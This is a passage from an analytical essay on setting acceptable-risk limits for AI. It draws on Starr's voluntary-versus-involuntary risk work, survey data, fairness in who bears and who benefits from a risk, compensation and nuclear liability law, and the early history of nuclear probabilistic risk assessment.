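In this model, waiting helps because research makes AI safer, whereas quasi-option value comes from learning how dangerous AI already is. The plan works only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's central case assumes. Below 57%, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the one-year deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity. Even when the plan works, the remaining 8% risk is far above any limit for reactors or aircraft.

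## Voluntary and involuntary exposure

A developer that decides how long to wait also decides how much risk other people will bear. Most people object more to a risk imposed on them than to one they choose, so a limit suited to skiing would probably be too loose for a danger that nobody can escape. It is harder to say how much too loose, but the best-known answer is a factor of 1,000, from Chauncey Starr's 1969 article in *Science*.

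### Starr's factor of 1,000

Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used bootstrapping, assuming that national accident records show how much risk society accepts and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. For each activity he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars, and plotted one against the other. Voluntary activities, such as skiing, lay near one curve, and involuntary ones, such as using electricity, lay near another. At the same benefit, the risk on the voluntary curve was about 1,000 times higher.

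Starr also suggested that accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. Part of his evidence was that accident rates in mining rose with about the cube of miners' wages.

Starr's factor of 1,000 applies to risk per hour of exposure, whereas most limits on individual risk apply to a year. A keen skier might spend 40 hours a year on the slopes, but someone with mains electricity is exposed to its risks for all 8,760 hours. Accepting 1,000 times more risk per hour from skiing than from electricity would then mean accepting less than five times more per year. Making a yearly limit 1,000 times stricter because exposure to AI is involuntary would therefore misapply Starr's result.

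Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined Starr's data, using a computer to find the best-fitting curves. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Because these exponents differ, no single ratio separates the two curves. Each doubling of the benefit would divide the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk by about 18, and beyond the point where the curves cross, people would seem to accept more involuntary than voluntary risk for the same benefit.

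Otway and Cohen did not trust the new curves either, because there were too few points. Starr's involuntary curve had four: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily. Otway and Cohen left it out, so their involuntary curve had only three points. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that valuing it by the utility companies' output would give only about $100. If risk rises with the cube of the benefit, moving a curve by a factor of ten along the benefit axis changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the whole gap Starr reported.

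The mining evidence was no stronger. Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 or so an hour that miners would have earned for the same work without the danger, and found that risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay rather than with its cube. They rejected a numerical ratio, but still thought that people care about control and about being able to avoid a risk.

### Lederberg's objection

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had attacked Starr's article on different grounds in a *Washington Post* column in January 1970. Starr had associated four deaths a year with a large conventional power station, and assumed that a reactor disaster would cause 10 fatal cancers per million people. With these figures, if a million people were exposed, a reactor could have a disaster every two and a half years without killing more people than the conventional station.

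Lederberg replied that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that the calculation ignored genetic damage and injury to unborn children. He also objected that he had more control over his risk of electrocution, which he could reduce below the average by paying for safer wiring and looking after his appliances. He could not buy similar protection from a reactor accident, and he was not sure where he could emigrate to escape one. He wanted the sponsors of untried technologies to bear the burden of risk instead of the public.

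Starr wrote back within a week that he had meant to show that owners who want to protect an expensive plant often require more safety than the public does. He argued that the point about wiring was irrelevant to comparing power stations, because homes use the same electricity whether it comes from coal or uranium. That is true of household accidents, but Lederberg's complaint was about accidents that householders could not prevent. Starr did accept that the wiring point was relevant to the difference between voluntary and involuntary risks.

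He also denied advocating any standard for what society should accept, and had only tried to describe the balance it had struck in the past. So the factor of 1,000, which did not survive the re-analysis, was not meant as a rule for setting limits.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants then judged how much safer each would have to be, or how much riskier it could become, to reach an acceptable level. Starr had treated existing risks as accepted ones, but only 40% of these judgments endorsed the existing risk, and half called for more safety.

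Starr's defenders could answer that people who asked for extra safety in the questionnaire didn't have to pay for it, although the instructions did tell them to weigh its cost.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. This time 66% of the judgments endorsed the existing risk and 26% called for more safety, which fits Starr's assumption better. But the replication gave less support to his claim about benefits. In 1978 people had accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, while the replication found no significant relationship.

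Respondents also rated how voluntary each risk was, from 1 for voluntary to 7 for involuntary. Skiing scored 1.57 and nuclear power 5.08. Commercial aviation scored 2.88 and motor vehicles 3.04, so both fell on the voluntary side of the scale, although Starr had used them for two of his four involuntary points.

Across the 30 activities, involuntary risks tended to be harder to control (a correlation of 0.80), newer (0.71) and less familiar to the people exposed (0.64). Skiing and nuclear power differ in all these ways, so if people do accept more risk from skiing, we cannot tell by comparing the two whether choice is the reason.

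It is unclear whether people accept more risk from voluntary activities. On average, respondents wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer, depending on the group, and nuclear power less than three times safer. These averages are hard to trust, though, because the same people were content with the risks from smoking and handguns. Neither study yields a number that could replace Starr's.

### The parts of voluntariness

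Calling a risk voluntary can mean that people consented to it, knew how large it was, could have avoided it, can control it once exposed, or are paid for bearing it. Risks often meet some of these conditions but not others.

| Case | Consent | Knowledge | Avoiding exposure | Control | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | Yes | Good | Easy | Considerable | None |
| Refinery job | Yes, by contract | Depends on the employer | Means losing the wage | Partial | Perhaps, in wages |
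| Flight | Yes | Rough | Usually possible | None | None |
| Home near a reactor | Only if people moved there knowingly | Often poor | Means moving house | None | Perhaps, in cheaper housing |
| Chatbot, risks of use | Yes, if the user chose it | Often poor | Usually possible | Partial | None |
| Chatbot, catastrophe | None | Poor even among experts | Impossible | None | None |

Airline passengers choose to fly, and many could stay at home, yet the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures is very strict. Regulators evidently don't treat passengers' consent as a reason for leniency, perhaps because passengers cannot inspect the engines or take over from the pilot. Passengers also face the same risk as everyone else on board, unlike skiers, who can keep their risk well below average by staying on the easy slopes.

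People's inability to control or avoid imposed risks is therefore a better reason than their lack of consent for treating those risks more strictly. A regulator can let people balance safety against pleasure themselves when they can adjust their own risk, but otherwise one limit applies to everyone. The regulator has to be able to justify that limit even to the most cautious person, although this does not mean that person should have a veto.

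This also explains why recreation is a poor precedent. Regulators generally do not limit the yearly risk of death that skiers may take, so the death rate among skiers is an accident rate, not a standard for acceptable risk. They set no limit because they respect skiers' choice, not because they think skiers' deaths matter less.

The refinery worker is a harder case. Signing the contract is a form of consent, but it means less if the refinery is the only large employer in town or if the company doesn't disclose its accident data. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from the British regulator HSE, sets the limit of tolerable risk for workers at 1 in 1,000 per year. That is ten times its limit for the public, a far smaller difference than Starr's.

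High pay is weak evidence that a company is paying people to take risks, although some economists would say that wages show what risks workers accept. Otway and Cohen cited guidance on pay under which danger accounts for at most 10% of an industrial wage. They also found that large American coal mines generally paid more than small ones despite having fewer accidents.

Attitudes to self-driving cars suggest that people may care about something besides their own control. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research in which people demanded substantially more safety from automated cars than from human drivers. One explanation is that people prefer a human driver even if the outcomes are identical. A driver who hands over to a computer loses control, but a taxi passenger never had it, so a stricter limit for driverless taxis needs some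 other justification, such as the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a crash.

There is also a case for giving voluntariness little weight. *Risk within reason* argues that society puts too little effort into reducing voluntary risks, such as those from cars and diet. A regulator who took the factor of 1,000 literally might spend as much to save one neighbour of a chemical plant as to save 1,000 motorists. Respect for choice is a good reason not to ban motorcycles, but it doesn't justify neglecting better helmets that would save lives without stopping anyone from riding.

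### Users and non-users of AI

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and checks the result is in much the same position as the skier. Someone whose employer requires them to use the chatbot is closer to the refinery worker, because they could lose their job if they refuse. If a landlord rejects a tenant's application based on an AI system's output, the tenant may not know that the system exists. Whether exposure to these harms is voluntary depends on who uses the product and on what terms.

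Whether a person chooses to use AI matters much less for a catastrophe. If someone uses an AI model to start a pandemic, it can kill people who have never used a chatbot as well as people who use one daily. Cancelling a subscription barely reduces a person's own risk. Moving house doesn't help either, so they have less control over their risk than someone living near a nuclear reactor, who can move away.

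Users who contribute to the larger risk by paying for a company's research have not thereby agreed to bear it, although a developer might argue that they have. Motorists add to air pollution without consenting to asthma, and even if they did consent, their consent would not cover a child who lives beside the road.

A single product can therefore need several reference classes:

- **Harm to an informed adult user:** Consumer products are a reasonable comparison, provided that the user can judge the risk and has other options.
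- **Harm to identifiable bystanders:** Road vehicles are closer, because a pedestrian did not choose the driver's car.
- **Catastrophe:** The comparison should be with hazards that people neither choose nor control, such as reactor accidents, and the lack of any escape is a reason to be stricter still.

Mixing up these classes could have serious consequences. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and its developer persuades a regulator to apply the British limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 per year, to all its risks because the users signed up willingly. The limit would then allow a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of human extinction, or 8 million expected deaths a year, 7 million of them among people who never used the product.

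The type of harm does not always show whether exposure was voluntary. Bad medical advice from a chatbot can harm the user who asked for it, but if that user is a parent, it may instead harm a child who never chose to rely on the chatbot. A regulator therefore has to ask who would be hurt as well as who agreed to the terms of service.

### Votes in place of consent

Nobody could obtain the consent of 8 billion people, and nobody could build a road or an airport if a single refusal were enough to stop it. Governments instead authorise risks on behalf of their citizens. If a legislature approved frontier AI after an open debate, it might seem reasonable to treat the risk as accepted by the public.

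*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public, rather than engineers or companies certifying themselves, should determine acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. No major jurisdiction has yet done so. The paper points out that AI is entering work, such as emergency medicine, where people have relied on instinct and never agreed on an acceptable failure rate. A public process would therefore have to create that agreement.

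The paper's model for such a process is the expert consensus that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. This example is an awkward model for public determination because passengers did not set the standard. But it does show that people can come to trust a number chosen by experts, especially when they can see how rarely aircraft crash and can choose not to fly.

A vote can only partly make up for the lack of individual choice about exposure. Legislators can call witnesses, so they can make a better-informed choice than most individuals would. They can also provide some collective control, since a government that licenses a reactor can later close it. That control would end with the decision to release an AI system if nobody could recall it afterward.

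Voters are also only a small share of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would decide for about 24 people abroad for every American. An international agreement would cover more people, but many of the governments signing it would not represent their citizens well.

Democratic approval can make imposing a risk more legitimate, but the risk is still imposed. Governments authorise nuclear plants, yet regulators still hold those plants to limits designed for people who did not choose the exposure. If AI's supporters won a vote, AI would be in the same position as an authorised reactor, and the vote would not justify a looser limit than the reactor's.

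### What Australians said they wanted

Surveys give some idea of what voters might authorise. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which questioned 933 Australians in 2025. Of the respondents, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

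Noetel contrasts this with forecasts that imply AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the figures and attributes them to a technical report, but neither article shows the calculation.

We can reconstruct most of the calculation. Noetel puts airline deaths at about 150 a year, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day. This matches the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, with about 330 people on each.

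The lowest forecast that Noetel cites is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The article does not define a catastrophe, but in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a forecasting project that used the term for the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10%, the expected toll would be:

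0.02 × 800 million = 16 million deaths, or about 213,000 a year over 75 years

That is only about 1,400 times the airline toll. To reach 4,000 times, some of the catastrophes have to be much worse. The figures fit if extinction accounts for about 0.4 of the 2 percentage points, which would bring the average to roughly 600,000 deaths a year.

If this reconstruction is right, the gap compares total deaths, whereas an aviation safety standard concerns the risk of each flight. If people flew ten times as often and each flight stayed as safe as it is now, airline deaths would rise to 1,500 a year and the gap would shrink to 400, even though the risk from AI had not changed.

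The gap is also different for an individual. On these forecasts, the average person's yearly chance of being killed by AI is about 1 in 13,000. Noetel gives the risk of death per flight as 1 in 30 million, so someone who takes ten flights a year has a yearly chance of 1 in 3 million of dying in one. For that person, AI is about 225 times riskier than flying. That ratio depends on forecasts that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

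Other researchers have made the same comparison with a broader definition of harm. In a study described by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 5 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even with pragmatic mitigations. Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech, a research group, said that such risks would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. But the harms in the study included financial losses and authoritarian takeover, which aviation's limit on catastrophic failures does not cover.

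Naming aviation may well have shaped the 94% result. Flying is a familiar example of a dangerous activity that engineers have made very safe, and few people would say that a powerful new technology should be less safe. Respondents might have agreed just as readily that AI should be as safe as medicines or bridges, which have different risk limits. Researchers could test this by naming aviation to some respondents, cars or medicines to others, and no comparison to the rest.

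People are concerned about AI regardless of the comparison, though. Charles Lyons-Jones of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that 64% of Australians say AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. A later Lowy survey, covered in Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026), put the figure at 65%. Such questions show that people are worried, but not what limit they would set. Xinhua also cites a survey of more than 30 countries in which Australians were among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, so people elsewhere might be less cautious.

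The SARA answers are hard to combine into one risk limit. About half of the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The rest accepted that risk or were undecided, yet almost everyone had asked for aviation-level safety. Even after the ten-year delay, a 0.5% risk would remain. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, that risk amounts to 4 million expected deaths, as many as airlines would cause in about 27,000 years at the present rate. People who backed the delay may have seen 0.5% as an improvement on 5% without regarding it as acceptable.

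## Who benefits and who bears the risk

People who never chose a risk may still benefit from its source. A town that had no say over a nearby power station gets electricity from it, while a village downwind of a smelter may breathe its fumes and get nothing in return. If both places face the same chance of death, the villagers seem to have the stronger complaint, and a risk limit set for the power station may be too loose for the smelter.

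### Three roles

The philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson divide the people involved in a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. The roles can overlap, so members of a town council that approves a local power station may hold all three.

*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) lists seven questions that accompany the model. They cover how much the exposed people benefit, whether the distribution is fair, and whether compensation could make it fairer. They also cover whether exposed people have a say, whether they have the relevant information, whether some of them (such as future generations) cannot take part at all, and whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends identifying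 who holds which roles, looking for troubling combinations of roles, and then weighing each person's risks against their own benefits.

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff sorted risky situations in a similar way. If each role belongs to one person, there are five possible patterns:

- **One person holds all three roles:** a climber on a mountain alone.
- **One person decides, and another benefits and bears the risk:** a parent who has a child vaccinated.
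- **One person decides and benefits, and another bears the risk:** a factory owner who saves money by releasing fumes over a neighbour's house.
- **One person decides and bears the risk, and another benefits:** a kidney donor.
- **Three people hold one role each:** an official who approves a landfill that serves one household and endangers another.

A climber has a reason to stop as soon as the danger outweighs the pleasure, so the decision to keep climbing is some evidence that the climb is worth it. A factory owner's decision to release fumes that other people breathe shows only that the fumes are worth it to the owner.

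In the *New York University Law Review*, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld identified settings in which ordinary cost-benefit analysis is fair as well as efficient, including those where people impose risks on each other, as motorists do, and those where a product endangers only its buyers. If a safety device adds £50 to the price of a ladder but prevents only £10 worth of injuries per buyer, buyers are better off without it. If the ladder usually fell on passers-by, buyers would save that money at other people's expense.

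If the decision-maker bears none of the risk, an independent regulator can take over the decision, and the acceptable level of risk need not change. But if the people exposed to the risk get none of the benefit, even a better decision-maker must still work out how much risk those people should bear for others.

### The argument for a stricter limit

Someone who thinks that such a mismatch justifies a stricter limit for AI than for another hazard *H* could argue as follows:

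1. A benefit does less to justify a risk if it goes to someone other than the person at risk.
2. The limit for *H* assumes that the people at risk receive a substantial share of the benefits.
3. The people at risk from AI receive a smaller share.
4. AI and *H* are alike in the other features that bear on acceptable risk.

If all four are true, the limit for AI should be stricter.

Medicine offers support for premise 1. By tradition, the risk to each patient in a clinical trial should be worth taking for that patient's own sake, however many future patients might gain from the results. But nobody could apply this standard everywhere. A delivery van, for example, endangers cyclists who ordered nothing. Almost every activity puts someone else at risk, so a right not to be put at risk would forbid almost everything, which *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012) calls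 the "problem of paralysis". Premise 1 avoids this problem by giving benefits to other people some weight, but not full weight.

Hansson's solution was to judge the whole system of risks rather than each risk separately. The cyclist also orders parcels and benefits from living in a society that allows deliveries. This argument can justify AI's risks only if the people AI endangers gain enough from it, or from other technologies that society permits on the same terms.

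Premise 2 is doubtful for some precedents. Britain's 1 in 10,000 limit applies to a nuclear plant's neighbours whether or not the plant supplies their electricity. If a limit already protects people who gain nothing from the hazard, lack of benefit is not a reason to tighten it further.

Even if the argument succeeds, the adjustment may be modest. Suppose *H* and AI have the same total benefits, but the people at risk from *H* receive all of its benefits while those at risk from AI receive only 20%. If benefits to other people count half as much, the weighted benefit of AI is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6 of that from *H*. If acceptable risk is proportional to benefit, the limit for AI should then be 40% lower than for *H*. Giving other people's benefits no weight would make it five times stricter than for *H*. By comparison, extending HSE's criterion from 50 deaths to extinction made it 160 million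 times stricter.

### Two projects with the same totals

Suppose two projects each affect a million people, cause 10 expected deaths a year and produce benefits worth £100 million. At £2 million per death, the harm comes to £20 million, so each project has a net benefit of £80 million.

In the shared project, everyone faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each year and receives £100. In the split project, 200,000 neighbours bear all the risk, at 1 in 20,000 each, and receive nothing, while the other 800,000 people receive £125 each. The neighbours' risk is equivalent to a loss of £100 each.

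Three tests give different results. A total-benefit test compares total benefits with total harms. An individual limit caps each person's risk, in this case at 1 in 10,000 per year. A fair-share test requires everyone at risk to gain more than the money value of their own risk. The last two rows of the table add payments from the people who benefit, and the final row also concentrates the same 10 deaths in a smaller neighbourhood.

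| Project | Total benefit | Individual limit | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Split, 200,000 neighbours | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Split, 200,000 neighbours paid £150 each | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Split, 50,000 neighbours paid £500 each | Pass | Fail | Pass |

An individual limit therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, since the neighbours' risk in the second row is within the limit and they still lose. A risk can also be unacceptable even when the people bearing it are fairly paid. In the final row, the neighbours receive £500 for a risk valued at £400, but that risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.

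Two of these tests match safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One principle requires nuclear facilities to yield an overall benefit, and the other requires that no individual bear an unacceptable risk of harm. A facility could satisfy both and still have the problem in the second row. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand propose rewording the principle on overall benefit to require that people near a facility also benefit, in money or in kind.

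### Compensation and its limits

Many economists would approve the split project even if the beneficiaries paid the neighbours nothing. On a view associated with Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a project is worthwhile if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Here, if each of the 800,000 beneficiaries paid £25, every neighbour could receive £100 and each beneficiary would still be £100 better off. Whether they should pay is a separate question, which the government might settle through taxes.

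This view is more attractive when a society approves many projects. If each project puts a different fifth of the population at risk, chosen at random, the average person gains (0.8 × £125) − (0.2 × £100) = £80 per project. Over many projects, nearly everyone ends up better off, without the expense of working out and compensating each person's loss. But if the same poor district hosts every project, its residents lose £100 each time.

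The philosopher Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities would often mean giving up a great deal, and that requiring actual compensation for the resulting harm is likely to be an important part of any compromise. Residents who are offered money to accept a reactor may see it as a bribe, though a clinic or cheaper electricity might seem less like one.

After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Extinction is the extreme case of such harm. The losses also couldn't even out over many projects, because there would be no later projects to benefit the losers.

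Developers could still pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At £2 million per death, a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction would mean paying each of 8 billion people £2,000 a year. The total would be £16 trillion a year, about a sixth of the world's annual output. Even this may be too little, because people usually price a small risk to themselves by assuming that their children and savings will survive them, which would not be true in an extinction.

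The prospect of compensation can't justify unequal risks when the harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it. But this doesn't show that extinction is unequally distributed, since an AI developer's chief executive would die along with everyone else. Compensation would be just as impossible if everyone shared AI's benefits equally, so the objection that nobody could be compensated is about irreversibility rather than fairness.

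### Nuclear liability law

Nuclear law partly remedies the mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk. Under the main international conventions, the company that earns money from operating a plant is liable for the damage from an accident even if it was not at fault. The company or its insurer has to pay, and neighbours don't have to prove negligence or work out which supplier made a faulty valve.

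The law also protects nuclear operators. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Victims can expect quick compensation, but the worst accidents could do far more damage than the cap covers.

Suppose an operator's liability is capped at $15 billion and its plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but only $150,000 of it falls on the operator and its insurers. A safety system that costs $500,000 a year and prevents the accident is worth its price to society, but the operator would lose money by buying it. Capped liability gives operators too little incentive to prevent the worst accidents, so regulators also need risk limits and safety rules.

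Using a nuclear risk limit for AI without the liability law that goes with it leaves out one of the protections that people near a reactor have. Kierans and colleagues emphasise that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise stay responsible when others misuse their systems. That responsibility would partly fill a gap in the American nuclear safety goals, which exclude sabotage.

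Liability could work for smaller AI disasters. At £2 million per death, an incident that killed 50 people would cost £100 million, which a large developer could pay. A pandemic that killed 10 million would cost £20 trillion, which would bankrupt any company and leave the victims' families with little of what they were owed. The threat of bankruptcy would still give the company a reason to be careful, but a disaster a hundredth of the size would give it just as strong a reason.

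### From vaccines to dangerous viruses

Vaccination is near one end of the scale because the person who risks the side effects also gets most of the protection. But the match is imperfect, as European regulators found with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Several countries suspended it in March 2021 after reports of rare blood clots (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022, *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*). By 22 March, the EU's database contained 86 cases of two unusual kinds of clot among some 25 million vaccinated people, about 1 in 290,000.

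COVID-19 killed about 0.3% of infected people in their late fifties. Someone that age with a 5% chance of infection while waiting for another vaccine would have had about a 1 in 6,700 risk of dying from COVID-19, more than 40 times the chance of a clot. Younger adults were much less likely to die of COVID-19 and more likely to get the clots. Some of the benefit of vaccinating them went to older people whom they might otherwise have infected.

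The European Medicines Agency maintained that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks at every age. Britain nevertheless offered people under 30, and later people under 40, a different vaccine. This moved its policy towards weighing each person's risk against that person's own benefit, even though the vaccine was clearly worthwhile overall. Because an alternative was available, the policy had much smaller drawbacks than refusing to vaccinate the young.

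People who live near a power station bear most of the local risk, while the electricity goes to a whole region, usually including them. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand discuss a small reactor that supplies only a private customer, such as an AI data centre. Its neighbours might face the same risk as they would from a public plant, but they would get none of the electricity. Any benefit to them would have to come from jobs, taxes or whatever the data centre produced.

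Research that deliberately makes viruses more transmissible or deadly is an extreme case, because an escaped virus could reach people anywhere, while the direct benefits (publications, grants and careers) go to a few researchers. In 2012, for example, scientists published experiments that had produced bird flu strains able to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters argue that such work helps everyone by improving vaccines and the surveillance of natural outbreaks. Critics doubt these benefits, and even a successful vaccine might reach poor countries last.

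In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) concluded that gain-of-function research is harder to justify if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody compensates those it harms. Selgelid treated fairness as a matter of degree, alongside seven other principles, so an unfair distribution counts against an experiment without automatically forbidding it. This approach fits the modest adjustment calculated above better than an outright veto.

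### Where AI falls on the scale

More than a billion people use AI, which makes it very different from virus research. But about seven in eight people worldwide do not use it, and they would also suffer in a catastrophe. Some of them benefit indirectly, for instance when AI helps a doctor spot a tumour.

Profit is a poor guide to who benefits. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $20 billion a year and has a billion users, who each get $100 a year more in value than they pay. The users together receive five-sixths of the benefit, but a founder who owns 1% of the company is entitled to $200 million of the profit, 2 million times what each user gains. Both sides of the argument about concentration can therefore be right, because most of the benefit may go to the public while the few people who decide how fast to proceed each have far more to gain than anyone else.

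The wide spread of benefits weakens premise 3 and therefore the case for a stricter limit. The founder's incentive, however, is a reason to have someone else apply the limit. A founder who would accept a 1% risk of death for $200 million a year might go ahead when a user with $100 at stake would refuse.

A risk should also be weighed only against the benefits of the decision that creates it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters may already have everything they need from last year's model. If the next model adds a risk of catastrophe, the old model's usefulness doesn't justify that risk. Early gains from the new model might go mainly to its developer and a few business customers, or the model might help cure a common disease and benefit almost everyone. A regulator would have to estimate who would benefit from each new model rather than rely on the total number of AI users.

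The best evidence on how experts see the roles in AI comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study whose estimates of catastrophe Neil Thompson compared with the standards in nuclear power and aviation. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups were to 24 kinds of AI risk and how responsible each group was for addressing them.

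| Group | Typical median vulnerability | Typical median responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4–5 | At most 3 |
| People affected by AI who may not use it | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| General-purpose AI developers | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | – | 4–5 |
| Providers of computing power and data | 2 | Comparatively low |

Saeri and colleagues infer that developers have too little incentive to be careful. A company that slows down to make its model safer loses ground to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

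However, the results do not show that AI needs a stricter limit than aircraft or reactors. As the study points out, aircraft passengers and people living near reactors are also more vulnerable than the engineers and regulators responsible for their safety. Those industries manage the problem with compulsory standards, enforcement, liability and a low tolerance for risk, whereas the equivalents for AI are new or missing. That is a strong argument for creating them, but AI could have these safeguards and still use a limit copied unchanged from another industry.

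The panel rated exposure and responsibility, but not how much each group gains from AI. The closest evidence is on a category that combines the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of benefits. On average, the experts gave this category an 18% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continued, and 11% with cost-effective precautions. It was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

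These are the expectations of AI risk specialists, some of whom volunteered for the study, so the panel may be more worried than other experts. The category also doesn't separate the fear that only a few people will benefit from AI from the fear that a few will gain too much power. AI could provide cheap medical advice to everyone and still give a few companies great political power. The benefits would then be widespread, and the main objection would be to who makes the decisions.

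Tests of driverless cars have a similar structure. *Dominating Risk Impositions* describes residents who share their streets with experimental cars. State officials and companies decide whether to allow the tests and have no legal duty to consult the residents. The residents might eventually benefit from safer roads, but that would not give them a say in the tests.

Like virus research, AI could cause a catastrophe that kills people anywhere. Its benefits are spread more like those of a power station, which supplies a large region but not everyone it endangers. A regulator who applied a power station's risk limit to AI would have to make it stricter to account for people who are exposed to the risk but don't benefit, and stricter still if the next model mainly benefited its developer.

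## How reliable the risk estimates must be

A regulator who adapted a power station's risk limit for AI would still have to determine whether an AI system met it. If nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of a thousand, two honest analysts could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions. Nuclear power and aviation have accepted methods for comparing a design with a limit, but the nuclear industry took decades to develop its method, and aviation's method excludes software.

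### How nuclear power got its numbers

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor overheats once in 10 million years. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mechanic has serviced both pumps wrongly, so that neither starts, the reactor overheats about once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often. Engineers call the failure of both pumps from a single cause a *common-cause failure*, and it is easy to overlook.

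American engineers struggled with such calculations for two decades. *WASH-1400*, an NRC history (Bartel, 2016), describes a 1953 proposal to use the chance of each small malfunction to calculate the chance of disaster at Hanford, a site that made plutonium for weapons. General Electric, which ran the site, realised within eight months that it could not get realistic figures. Its engineers could not imagine every way a reactor might fail, and its statisticians did not understand reactors. When the government studied reactor accidents in 1957, some experts refused to give any probability, because doing so would suggest that somebody could know it.

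In the mid-1960s a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower estimate, a reactor might run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials blamed the range on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, and did not publish the study.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full PRA of nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people who used *fault trees*, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and *event trees*, which work forwards from a first fault to its possible consequences. The NRC announced that a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. That is 2,500 times lower than the limit on prompt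 deaths in the agency's later safety goal.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. They praised its methods, but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They also thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, because the team had too little data, could not quantify common-cause failures and had used some questionable statistics. The team had examined only two reactors.

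The NRC accepted these criticisms in January 1979, in a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the figure for overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use PRA to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but they could estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail only if they had adequate data.

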